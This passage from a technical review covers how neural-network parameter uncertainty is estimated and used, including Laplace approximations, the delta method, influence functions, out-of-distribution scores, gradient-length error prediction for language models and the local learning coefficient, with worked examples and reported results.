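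The slopes show that the scales were also fairly close. On MNIST, the variance from inverse E was about 1.8 times that from the sandwich, a small difference compared with that in the regression. One reason is that neither network had memorised its training data. Training and test accuracy were 97.9% and 98.1% on MNIST, and 70.1% and 68.7% on CIFAR-10. The training labels could therefore still behave somewhat like draws from the model, which keeps E close to F. The MNIST variances were in the same order as in the regression, with inverse E giving the highest and the sandwich the lowest. We would expect this if the network fitted its labels slightly better than its own probabilities implied.

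Damping also made the results more similar. Nilsen and colleagues trained with weight decay of 0.01 and added 0.01 to the diagonals of both H and E, including the E in the middle of the sandwich. In a direction where the data contribute no curvature, all three formulas then give the same variance, 1/(0.01N). Without the addition to E, the sandwich would give zero. Damping explains only part of the agreement on ordinary test images, because parameter changes in the flattest directions barely affected the predictions for those images.

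The raw Hessian H had negative eigenvalues even with weight decay, and the comparison used a modified version. Nilsen and colleagues computed only the 1,500 largest eigenvalues for MNIST and the 2,500 largest for CIFAR-10, and gave all the other directions a single positive value. This modification removes the part of H that differs most from E.

In a follow-up, *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap* (2021), Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues compared the uncertainties from inverse E with the spread of predictions across 100 networks, each trained on a resampled dataset from different random initial weights. The squared correlation was 0.94 for MNIST and 0.90 for CIFAR-10, but the uncertainties from inverse E were too high on MNIST and too low on CIFAR-10. The sandwich would have reduced the excess on MNIST, where its standard deviations were about a quarter lower, but it would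 not have helped on CIFAR-10, where they were also slightly lower. Nilsen and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to networks reaching different minima, a source of variation that the curvature around a single minimum can't measure.

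## From parameter covariance to uncertainty about a prediction

A parameter covariance describes how far a network's weights could plausibly move, but users usually want to know how much a prediction would change as a result. The delta method converts the covariance into a variance for the prediction, and also requires only the prediction's gradient with respect to the weights.

### The delta method

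Write f(θ) for a prediction, u for its gradient at the trained parameters θ*, and Σ for any of the parameter covariances from the previous section. The derivation has two steps:

1. Replace the prediction with its linear approximation, f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + uᵀ(θ − θ*).
2. Take the variance of both sides. Since f(θ*) is a constant, only uᵀθ varies, which gives Var[f] ≈ uᵀΣu.

Schmitt and colleagues prove that if the parameters have a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is proportional to 1/N, the error in this variance shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1.5). The variance itself shrinks as 1/N, so the approximation's relative error also shrinks with more data.

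The prediction can be a quantity other than the network's own output. Suppose 90 of 100 patients survive a year, so a model with one parameter estimates the yearly survival rate as θ = 0.9. The variance of this estimate is 0.9 × 0.1/100, so its standard deviation is 0.03. If the rate stays constant, the chance of surviving ten years is θ¹⁰ = 0.35. The gradient of θ¹⁰ is 10θ⁹ = 3.9, so the standard deviation of the ten-year estimate is about 3.9 × 0.03 = 0.12. Schmitt and colleagues simulated this kind of problem, where the true variance is known. The typical delta-method estimate was close to the true variance, while estimates from ten resampled fits were more scattered.

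For a classifier, uᵀΣu covers only part of the uncertainty. If π is the probability of a label, the total variance of that label is the average of π(1 − π) plus the variance of π, taken over plausible parameters. The variance of π is the epistemic part, which more data could reduce, and the average of π(1 − π) is the aleatoric part, which would remain. If half of the plausible parameter settings give π = 0.4 and half give 0.6, the epistemic part is 0.01 and the aleatoric part is 0.24. If half give 0 and half give 1, the total is still 0.25, but all of it is epistemic.

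### Why sampled weights underfit

Instead of using the delta method, we could draw weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw, and measure the spread of the outputs. In practice, the sampled networks often fit the training data badly when the covariance comes from the GGN, so this method is not necessarily more accurate, even though it keeps the network's nonlinearity.

Take a network with two weights and no activation function, f = w₂w₁x. Suppose both weights are 1 after training on 100 examples with x = 1, and the prior precision is 1. The total GGN is 200 along the direction that raises both weights equally and zero along the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The Gaussian therefore has variances of 1/201 and 1 in these directions. If we raise w₁ by t and lower w₂ by t, the network's output at x = 1 becomes (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², while the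 linearised network's output stays at 1.

| | Average output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 | – |
| Sampled weights, original network | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Sampled weights, linearised network | 1 | 0.10 |

Even with 10,000 examples, the average output of the sampled networks is still about 0.5, because the flat direction keeps its prior variance however much data there is.

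The mismatch arises because G is the curvature of the linearised network. With squared error, the Gaussian built from G is exactly that network's posterior, so large steps along a flat direction are harmless there but can ruin the original network's fit. Linearised Laplace removes the mismatch by also predicting with the linearised network, and its variance is uᵀΣu, as in the delta method. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, credit the approach to Khan and colleagues (2019) and Immer and colleagues (2021).

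### Checking the intervals against held-out labels

Coverage tests calibration directly, because a 95% interval should contain about 95% of new labels. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* measured coverage for a network with 2,701 parameters, fitted to a curve with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With 1,000 training points, sampling the weights gave a poor average fit and very wide intervals. Linearising the network centred the intervals on the trained network's prediction and made them much narrower. But the nominal 95% intervals then contained only about 75% of held-out labels with 100 training points, and about 40% with 1,000.

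The intervals appear to describe only the uncertainty of the curve, but held-out labels also contain noise, so the low coverage probably doesn't indicate a serious failure of linearised Laplace. The method kept at most 50 directions of the parameter space, so the average variance of the curve is at most about 50/N times the noise variance. For N = 1,000, two standard deviations of the curve are then 0.045, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. We calculate that such intervals would contain about 34% of new labels for N = 1,000 and about 75% for N = 100, close to the reported figures. Including the noise variance in the intervals should remove most of the shortfall.

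The paper's remedy is to divide the training loss by N in the posterior, so that the variance no longer shrinks with more data. The resulting intervals had the intended coverage with only two directions, and they barely changed between 50 and 1,000 training points. Epistemic uncertainty would shrink with 20 times as much data, so these intervals must reflect label noise instead.

In a regular statistical model, epistemic variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, confirm that linearised Laplace approaches this rate. In image classifiers, where they mostly used dropout, ensembles and sampling, epistemic uncertainty usually followed a power law in dataset size and did not become negligible. But when they applied a Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights of Phi-2, a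 small language model, the uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They suggest that the fine-tuning data made little difference because pretraining had already used so much data. A strong prior could have the same effect, because directions with little curvature keep their prior variance.

### Variance, leverage and influence

In the three-point regression y = θx, the gradient of the prediction at x is x itself, and the total curvature is 14. With unit noise, the variance of the prediction is x²/14, which is 9/14 at x = 3. This is also the leverage of the third point. To see why, write the prediction in terms of the three labels:

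3θ = (3y₁ + 6y₂ + 9y₃)/14.

The coefficient of y₃, 9/14, is the leverage. If each label has independent unit noise, the prediction's variance is (9 + 36 + 81)/14² = 126/196 = 9/14, which equals the leverage. The prediction at a high-leverage point therefore includes most of the noise in that point's label.

The same variance appears in the influence formula. Let eᵢ be the prediction error at example i, the prediction minus the label. For squared error, the example's loss gradient is eᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the gradient of the prediction. With C as the total curvature, removing the example shifts the parameters by about C⁻¹uᵢeᵢ. Its own prediction therefore changes by about

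uᵢᵀC⁻¹uᵢ eᵢ = vᵢeᵢ,

the variance of the prediction times its error.

| Point removed | Error | Variance | Error × variance | Variance from the other two points | True change in its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.214 | 1/14 | 0.015 | 1/13 | 0.016 |
| (2, 2) | 0.429 | 4/14 | 0.122 | 4/10 | 0.171 |
| (3, 4) | −0.357 | 9/14 | −0.230 | 9/5 | −0.643 |

The point (2, 2) has the largest error, but (3, 4) has the most influence because its prediction has a higher variance. Multiplying the variance by the error gives the exact influence if we compute the variance without the removed point. For (3, 4), this is 9/5 × (−0.357) = −0.643. Using the variance from all three points gives the ordinary influence estimate, with its usual leverage error.

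*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu et al., 2023) derives this relationship from Bayes' rule by dividing an example's likelihood out of the posterior. It also extends the relationship to classifiers, where eᵢ is the predicted probability minus the label and vᵢ is the variance of the logit. In three small image classifiers, variances from K-FAC gave roughly the right ranking of training images by how far each image's prediction moved when the model was retrained without that image. An image's influence on predictions for other images is usually smaller, so it is harder to verify by retraining.

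They also used vᵢeᵢ to estimate the loss on new data. Adding vᵢeᵢ to the network's output on training example i approximates the output it would give without that example, so averaging the loss over these shifted outputs estimates the leave-one-out loss. This estimate almost perfectly matched the test loss as they varied the strength of weight decay, which is evidence that the variances are about the right size overall, though individual errors could average out. During training with SGD, the estimate tracked the test loss poorly with a diagonal GGN and better with K-FAC. Both versions got worse when the network overfitted, as we would expect, because memorised examples get influence estimates near zero.

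### Storing only the steep directions

For a large network, even a compressed covariance can take too much memory. Let kⱼ and vⱼ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the total curvature, and α the prior precision. The variance of a prediction is then

uᵀΣu = (1/α)[‖u‖² − Σⱼ kⱼ/(kⱼ + α) (vⱼᵀu)²].

The term ‖u‖²/α is the variance before seeing any data, and each term in the sum is how much the data reduce it along one direction. The reduction is very small along flat directions, so we can leave them out. Leaving out directions can only make the estimate too high, as it did at the small clinic, where keeping only the steepest direction gave a variance of 1 instead of 1/3.

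Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) use this formula in SCOD, the method introduced in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. In one pass through the training data, they multiply each example's Fisher matrix by small random matrices and add the results to form a sketch, from which they recover the steepest directions of F. The sketch takes about six times as much memory as those directions. For each new input, SCOD computes the expected change in the network's output distribution when the weights vary according to the Laplace approximation. With one output and Gaussian noise, this change is proportional to uᵀΣu.

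SCOD still has to store k directions, each as large as the model. For 100 directions and 200 million parameters, that is 80 GB at four bytes per number. Miani and colleagues avoid this with the Lanczos algorithm, which produces directions one at a time and needs only the last few to find the next:

1. Run one step of Lanczos on the GGN to get a new direction.
2. Compress it to s numbers with a fast random transform, and save only the compressed version.
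3. After k steps, make the compressed directions perpendicular to one another.
4. For a new input, compress its gradient in the same way. Subtract the squared length of the part that lies along the saved directions from the squared length of the whole gradient.

With s = 100,000, the 100 directions take up 40 MB and the random transform takes up another 0.8 GB. Miani and colleagues prove that making the directions perpendicular after compression instead of before adds only a small error. Their score omits the eigenvalues, so it treats every saved direction as perfectly determined and all others as undetermined. The score can rank inputs, but it isn't a variance usable as an error bar.

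### Results on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test these scores by training a network on one dataset and checking whether the scores are higher for inputs from another. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so random scoring would give 0.5. The table shows results from Miani and colleagues, who let each method store three times as many numbers as the network has parameters.

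| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other photographs) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
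| CelebA (faces) | Food-101 (food) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Sketched Lanczos did best in most of their tests, partly because it could keep many more directions than low-rank Laplace in the same memory. But both low-rank methods usually assigned the network trained on digits less uncertainty on clothing than on digits. The diagonal version separated the same images well, so the gradients contained the information needed to distinguish them. For a 200-million-parameter network trained on ImageNet, the AUROC of sketched Lanczos ranged from 0.37 to 0.83 depending on which class the researchers had left out of training.

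Sharma and colleagues used more realistic shifts in some of their tests, such as from red wine to white wine, and from runway images taken on clear mornings to images from other times and weather. With a single trained network, SCOD often matched an ensemble of five, and it took less time than a K-FAC Laplace approximation that sampled weights. Using only the last layers often improved detection, even though leaving out parameters removes variance. This can happen because detection depends on the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and early layers may represent generic features that are little help in recognizing an unusual image. On CIFAR-10, SCOD with all layers did worse than the entropy of the network's output probabilities, which requires no curvature.

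### Why unfamiliarity is an imperfect test

Epistemic uncertainty measures how much plausible parameter settings disagree about a prediction, and they can agree even when the input is unfamiliar. Grünefeld and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier far from its decision boundary. Suppose the logit is θx and the data give θ = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. At x = 1, the probability is 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.04. At x = 10, the logit is 10 ± 2, but the probability is above 0.999 for almost every plausible θ, and the delta method gives it a standard deviation of only 0.0001. This low score is correct for the probability, even if the training data had no inputs beyond x = 2. A score based on the logit would be ten times higher at x = 10 than at x = 1, so the test result can depend on which output we differentiate.

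Familiar inputs can also have high epistemic uncertainty. The small clinic's patients are in the training data, but the prediction for them has a variance of 1/2 because there are only two of them. A detection test would count this high variance as a mistake. The AUROC also does not depend on the scale of the variances, so a method whose variances are all 100 times too small gets the same AUROC as a calibrated one.

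These objections apply when we use detection to judge an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If the aim is to warn a robot's operator about unusual camera images, detection is the right test, and a low AUROC is a real failure.

### Uncertainty in a weather forecast

Schmitt and colleagues tested their Delta Variances on GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead and can be run repeatedly on its own output to forecast up to ten days. They retrained a smaller version, with half as many layers and a 4-degree grid instead of a 0.25-degree one, and also trained a convolutional network. For each network, they chose 126 quantities to forecast in six capital cities, including rainfall, the cube of wind speed (which determines a turbine's power) and the highest temperature in an area.

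A five-day forecast takes 20 steps of the network, and the gradient of the final quantity passes back through all of them. The same diagonal covariance E applies to every quantity. Delta Variances need one gradient per forecast, while the comparison methods used ten separately trained networks or ten random dropout masks.

The true epistemic variance is unknown here, so the tests compared predicted uncertainty with forecast errors from 2018 to 2021. They measured how strongly the two correlated, how quickly the average error fell as the most uncertain forecasts were left out, and how probable the observed weather was under the predicted distribution. Ensembles were best on average, but Delta Variances came close with much less computation. Scaling each layer's contribution by its own multiplier, fitted to earlier data, improved Delta Variances further.

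This was a weaker test of calibration. For the probability measure, Schmitt and colleagues fitted both a scaling factor and a constant noise variance, so the original scale of the variances did not matter. A correlation with forecast errors also doesn't prove that uncertain parameters caused them. In unstable weather, a forecast may be sensitive both to the parameters and to small errors in the starting conditions, so a large gradient could predict an error that more training data would not reduce.

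### Using the gradient's length alone

Grünefeld and colleagues set the covariance to a constant times the identity matrix, the simplest choice. The variance is then proportional to ‖u‖², the squared length of the prediction's gradient, and computing it requires one backward pass and no training data. They defend this choice partly by arguing that damping outweighs curvature in large models. The earlier evidence on language models only partly supports that claim.

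The method was tested on small problems where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, can approximate the full posterior. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each estimate and the variance from the sampled posterior.

| Problem | Gradient length | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, linear boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR pattern | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
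| Several classes, clusters | 0.97 | – |
| Several classes, spirals | 0.91 | – |
| Several classes, concentric rings | 0.97 | – |
| Regression, linear | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In the two-class problems, accounting for curvature made almost no difference. One reason is again that both estimates share the factor π(1 − π), which comes from the gradient of a probability. We would have to compare the sampled variance with π(1 − π) alone to know how much the rest of the gradient adds. Regression has no such factor. In the nonlinear regression, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 15,000 times the smallest, and ignoring this difference clearly reduced accuracy.

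Grünefeld and colleagues expect the approximation to improve in larger networks. On a rings problem, the correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, fell to 0.66 with about 17,000, and rose to 0.87 with a million. They then used a reference that requires less computation for networks of up to 67 million parameters, and the rank correlation stayed at or above 0.96. But this reference assumes that the parameters vary independently, so comparing against it can't reveal errors from ignoring their correlations. The Pearson correlation also fell from 0.79 in the 266,000-parameter network to 0.70 in the largest one. The results therefore don't establish a steady improvement that we could extrapolate to language models with billions of parameters.

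### Curvature from substitute data

Developers rarely publish a language model's training data, so outsiders have to estimate the model's curvature from other text. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this can be worse than using no curvature. Substitute text raises the curvature in the directions it uses, which makes the model look certain about similar text whether or not it learned much from it. Directions the substitute doesn't use look undetermined, even if the real training data fixed them precisely.

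They first showed this with small classifiers of points in a plane, where the true uncertainty should be about the same in the top and bottom halves. For concentric rings, the ratio of top to bottom uncertainty was 1.06 with the gradient's length alone, 0.05 with curvature from only the top half of the data, and 19 with curvature from only the bottom half.

For a test on text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories. They estimated the last layer's curvature from posts on one broad topic at a time and compared the resulting uncertainties with those from all topics together. The table shows the rank correlation between the two uncertainties and how much their ratio varied across topics, as a fraction of the average ratio.

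| Source of curvature | Rank correlation | Variation across topics |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of all topics | 0.984 | 0.13 |
| None (gradient length) | 0.979 | 0.21 |
| Science | 0.962 | 0.33 |
| Recreation | 0.946 | 0.40 |
| Computing | 0.928 | 0.60 |
| Politics and religion | 0.920 | 0.57 |

Every estimate from a single topic was lowest, relative to the reference, on that topic. Mixing topics helped only sometimes. Of the ten estimates from mixtures of two or three topics, two varied less than the gradient's length did.

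This is good evidence against estimating curvature from narrow text. It is weaker evidence against using broad web text. The sample of all topics did slightly better than no curvature, and broad web text may resemble a pretraining corpus about as well as that sample resembled the newsgroup data. The gradient's length was inaccurate too, overstating uncertainty about computing and understating it about recreation. A direct test is possible with OLMo, whose developers have published its training data.

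### Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct

Grünefeld and colleagues then applied gradient lengths to four open language models from 2024 or earlier, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The researchers differentiated the average probability of each answer's tokens and tested whether the squared gradient length separated correct answers from incorrect ones. In the table, the aleatoric score is the average of π(1 − π) over the tokens. P(True) is the probability the model assigns, when asked, to its own answer being correct. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers.

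| Score | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (gradient length) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the epistemic score was close to chance. On TruthfulQA, it was statistically indistinguishable from P(True) and semantic entropy, but adding it to the aleatoric score raised the AUROC by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054). The gradient's main advantage is speed. It took at most 0.15 seconds per answer, while the methods that generate further answers took 3 to 11 seconds.

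Parameter uncertainty does not detect errors that the data repeat consistently, which explains the weak result on factual recall. Suppose a faulty instrument adds 5 to every response at the large clinic. The model's prediction is then wrong by 5, but its variance is still 1/98, because all 98 patients share the same error. Similarly, if a falsehood appears many times in the training text, every plausible parameter setting may reproduce it, and collecting more of the same text would make the model more certain of it. The gradient's length can also miss confident errors, because the factor π(1 − π) is small for any confident answer, true or false. When π rises from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor alone makes the squared gradient more than 600 times smaller.

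Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA suits the method better because popular misconceptions compete with correct answers in the training text, so plausible parameter settings can give different answers. The results for individual models were less consistent than this explanation implies. For Phi-4, the epistemic score was 0.63 on TruthfulQA but 0.42 on TriviaQA, so wrong answers on TriviaQA tended to have shorter gradients than correct ones.

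The unknown constant in front of the identity matrix also differs between models. When the researchers learned the relationship between gradient length and correctness from three models and applied it to the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.44 on TriviaQA and 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Dividing by the squared length of the parameter vector did not help. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the score separately for each model, on questions with known answers.

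## Flat directions, where the quadratic approximation itself fails

The quadratic approximation treats the loss as a bowl with a single lowest point. In a neural network, many parameter settings usually fit the training data equally well, and they form curves and surfaces. Even the exact Hessian describes the loss only close to the point where training stopped, so it can be misleading about which other settings fit the data well.

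Consider the model f = abx, trained with half the squared error on data that require the product ab to be 1. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all fit perfectly, as does every other point on the curve ab = 1. For one example with x = 1, the Hessian on this curve is

H = [b² 1; 1 a²],

with eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (a, −b), which points along the curve.

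The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at one point of the curve. This model is the two-weight network from the previous section, where 100 examples give the Gaussian at (1, 1) a variance of 1 along the flat direction and 1/201 across it. The setting (2, 0), which predicts 0 for every input, is only 1.4 standard deviations from the centre, while (2, 0.5), which fits perfectly, is 5.1 standard deviations away. This happens because the Gaussian is stretched along the tangent at (1, 1), and the curve bends away from that line.

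### Unused units and surplus parameters

Larger networks have many more flat directions. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the training loss. The same is true of a unit's incoming weights if its outgoing weights are all zero.

In the model f = abx, both happen at once if the training set has two examples with x = 1 and labels of +1 and −1. The best value of ab is then 0, so the minima are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. Every entry of the Hessian is zero at the crossing, even though large values of ab fit the data poorly. Weight decay pushes unused units towards points like this, because it shrinks any weight that can shrink without raising the training loss.

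Having more parameters than data also creates flat directions. With a million parameters, 10,000 examples and 10 outputs, the GGN has rank at most 100,000, so at least 900,000 directions have no curvature.

Some of these directions are harmless redundancies, such as the one along ab = 1, where the network computes the same function for every input. Others leave the training predictions unchanged but alter predictions elsewhere, which is real epistemic uncertainty. The curvature is zero in both cases, but the query's gradient differs between them. The gradient of abx is x(b, a), which is perpendicular to the curve's tangent (a, −b), so a linearised prediction doesn't change in that direction. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why linearised Laplace works when sampling the weights fails. Their explanation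 implies that sampled weights should fit better when there are fewer flat directions, and they confirmed this by adding training data while keeping the network's size fixed.

### The same function with different curvature

If we multiply a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network's outputs stay the same but its gradients and curvature change. Without damping, these changes cancel in uᵀC⁻¹v whenever C is invertible. Damping and the usual Gaussian prior break the cancellation because they add the same constant to the curvature in every direction, whatever the scale of the weights.

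*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) derives the prior precision that maximises the marginal likelihood for a model with one ReLU unit. For positive inputs and weights, the model's output is abx. The table applies the formula to one example with x = 1 and unit noise.

| Weights (a, b) | Curvature | Variance with prior precision 1 | Selected prior precision | Variance with selected precision |
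|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

All three rows describe the same function, so the variance of its prediction should be the same in each row. Damped influence scores in this model vary by the same factors as the variances in the third column. With 100 examples instead of one, those variances would agree to within 1%, so the problem mainly affects directions that the data determine poorly.

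Pal and Rai solve it by converting every network to a standard scale before fitting the Laplace approximation:

1. For each hidden unit, compute the length s of its incoming weights (including the bias) and the length t of its outgoing weights.
2. Rescale the unit so that s^(1−ρ) = t^ρ, where ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the two lengths are equal.
3. Repeat for all units until the weights stop changing, because rescaling one layer affects its neighbours.
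4. Fit the Laplace approximation to the rescaled network, and choose ρ and the prior precision by marginal likelihood.

One test used a small Fashion-MNIST classifier and 20 randomly rescaled copies with identical outputs. The ordinary method selected prior precisions that differed across the copies by a factor of up to 4.1, and the resulting class probabilities differed by up to 0.26. The new method removed both differences. Random rescaling can also reverse a comparison between models. The marginal likelihood at the standard scale was higher for a network of width 64 than for one of width 128, but the ordinary marginal likelihood was always higher for the wider network when the narrower one had been rescaled strongly and the wider one only slightly.

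These random rescalings are much more extreme than anything ordinary training produced. Across the rescaled copies, the logarithm of the selected prior precision had a standard deviation of 0.356, compared with 0.016 across networks trained separately. The results for networks that were not rescaled are therefore more relevant in practice, and they are mixed. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with K-FAC, the standard scale reduced the negative log-likelihood from 0.877 to 0.734. The network's average confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.64, still well below its accuracy of 0.77. For the last layers of three ResNets on CIFAR-100, the method made almost no difference.

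The method requires an activation such as ReLU, where scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. It also doesn't work across normalisation layers, so it can't be applied directly to a whole modern transformer.

### Taking many small steps

Roy and colleagues instead replace the single Gaussian with a random walk, which they call Laplace diffusion. At each small step, they recompute the GGN at the current parameters and move only in directions that change the training predictions, taking longer steps where the curvature is lower. In the model abx, the walk changes the product ab but never moves along the curve of equivalent settings of a and b. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking the whole walk in one step.

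The table compares the methods on networks with 44,000 parameters (MNIST and FashionMNIST) and 270,000 parameters (CIFAR-10). The AUROC again measures how well each method distinguishes familiar images from those of another dataset.

| Test | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, MNIST | 0.146 | 0.926 | 0.987 |
| Accuracy, FashionMNIST | 0.098 | 0.862 | 0.906 |
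| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 0.717 | 0.863 | 0.905 |
| AUROC, MNIST against FashionMNIST | 0.500 | 0.758 | 0.909 |
| AUROC, FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.495 | 0.625 | 0.759 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.599 | 0.854 | 0.862 |

All three methods used the same prior precision, so tuning it separately for each might narrow the gaps. The walk also takes more computation and needs the full GGN. Pal and Rai prove that K-FAC scales correctly when we rescale ReLU units. But K-FAC drops the curvature between layers, so it loses flat directions like the one in the model abx.

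### Measuring volume instead of curvature

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes minima by the volume of low-loss parameters around them. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to individual trained networks. They consider the volume of nearby parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum, and ask how quickly it shrinks as ε falls.

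In a quadratic bowl, the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum has a width proportional to √ε in each direction, so with p parameters its volume is proportional to ε^(p/2). Near a degenerate minimum, the volume is proportional to ε^c for some c smaller than p/2, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent c is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Volume left after halving ε |
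|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 50% |
| (ab − 1)² | 1/2 | 71% |
| a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 84% |

Doubling the LLC gives an effective number of parameters. For the loss (ab − 1)², this number is 1, since the data determine only the product ab. MacKay's count of determined parameters is also close to 1, because one direction is steep and the other is flat. The two measures disagree where lines of minima cross, as they do at the origin for the loss a²b². The Hessian is zero there, so MacKay's count is 0, but twice the LLC is still 1.

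The LLC doesn't change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, including ReLU rescaling. It also determines the marginal likelihood's penalty for complexity, which grows as the LLC times log N for N examples. For a regular model with p parameters, the penalty is (p/2) log N. Pal and Rai say their method makes the Laplace formula consistent under rescaling but doesn't correct this penalty.

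To estimate the LLC, Lau and colleagues sample parameters near the trained ones with probability proportional to

exp(−NβL(θ) − (τ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²).

Here β controls how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss, and τ controls how strongly it is concentrated near θ*. The estimate is Nβ times the average amount by which the sampled loss exceeds L(θ*), with β = 1/log N. In a quadratic bowl, each direction with curvature k = Nβh adds ½k/(k + τ) to the estimate, so the total is half of MacKay's count with τ as the prior precision.

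In tests on ResNet-18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. The sampling used to estimate the LLC can take many passes through the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a different estimate of local volume that needs only a few samples.

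### Influence as a covariance of losses

The LLC is one number for a whole network, so it can't identify influential examples. Kreer and colleagues use the same kind of sampling to define Bayesian influence functions, which can. Suppose we multiply example i's loss by a weight wᵢ in the sampling distribution. Differentiating the average query loss with respect to wᵢ gives

−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_q),

where ℓ_q is the query's loss and the covariance is over the sampled parameters. Removing the example lowers wᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted rise in the query's loss is Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_q). Computing this requires no inverse matrix and no per-example gradients, only the losses of both examples at each sampled setting.

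For a quadratic training loss, we can recover the classical formula in three steps, with β = 1:

1. The sampling distribution is Gaussian, with mean θ* and covariance (NH + τI)⁻¹.
2. For small shifts δ from θ*, the two losses change by about gᵢᵀδ and uᵀδ.
3. Their covariance is therefore uᵀ(NH + τI)⁻¹gᵢ, which is the damped influence score divided by N, with damping λ = τ/N.

The approximation in step 2 drops the curvature of the individual losses. For removing a patient from the small clinic in the first section, with negligible τ, the classical estimate is 0.5, the exact covariance is 0.625, and the true change is 1.5. The covariance doesn't correct for leverage because it is still a derivative taken with the patient at full weight.

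Estimating influence from the covariance of sampled losses does help where lines of minima cross. In the model abx with labels of +1 and −1, they cross at a = b = 0. Every loss gradient is zero there, so classical influence scores are zero with any amount of damping. But removing the +1 example changes the best value of ab from 0 to −1, which raises the loss on a query with label +1 by 1.5. The covariance is positive because the losses on the example and the query rise and fall together as the sampled value of ab changes.

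*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) emphasises that sampling also works at points that are not minima, so researchers can follow an example's influence through training. Luo and colleagues used sampling to compare original and rewritten training responses at successive checkpoints, with the same sampled parameters for both versions.

### Retraining results

Kreer and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient of a random batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ* and adds random noise. After each step, they compute the losses of all the training examples and queries they want to compare.

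They tested the method on a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters, which they retrained 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They repeated the whole experiment five times. Bayesian influence and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, with EK-FAC slightly ahead on large sets of training images and Bayesian influence ahead on small ones. Both did better than plain gradient dot products and TRAK, which used only one trained model here. EK-FAC was about five times faster than Bayesian influence.

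The LDS values are hard to interpret. They varied substantially between repetitions, and the researchers trained the scored network for eight epochs but the retrained ones for only one. Their printed formula also correlates predictions with outcomes across queries within each retrained model, whereas the usual LDS correlates them across retrained models for each query. The comparison between methods is still informative, but the values may not be comparable with those from other studies.

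Bayesian influence did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 100 random halves of the data. The LDS was 0.110 for Bayesian influence, 0.198 for gradient dot products and 0.221 for EK-FAC, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The Bayesian influence score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings.

### Cost on larger models

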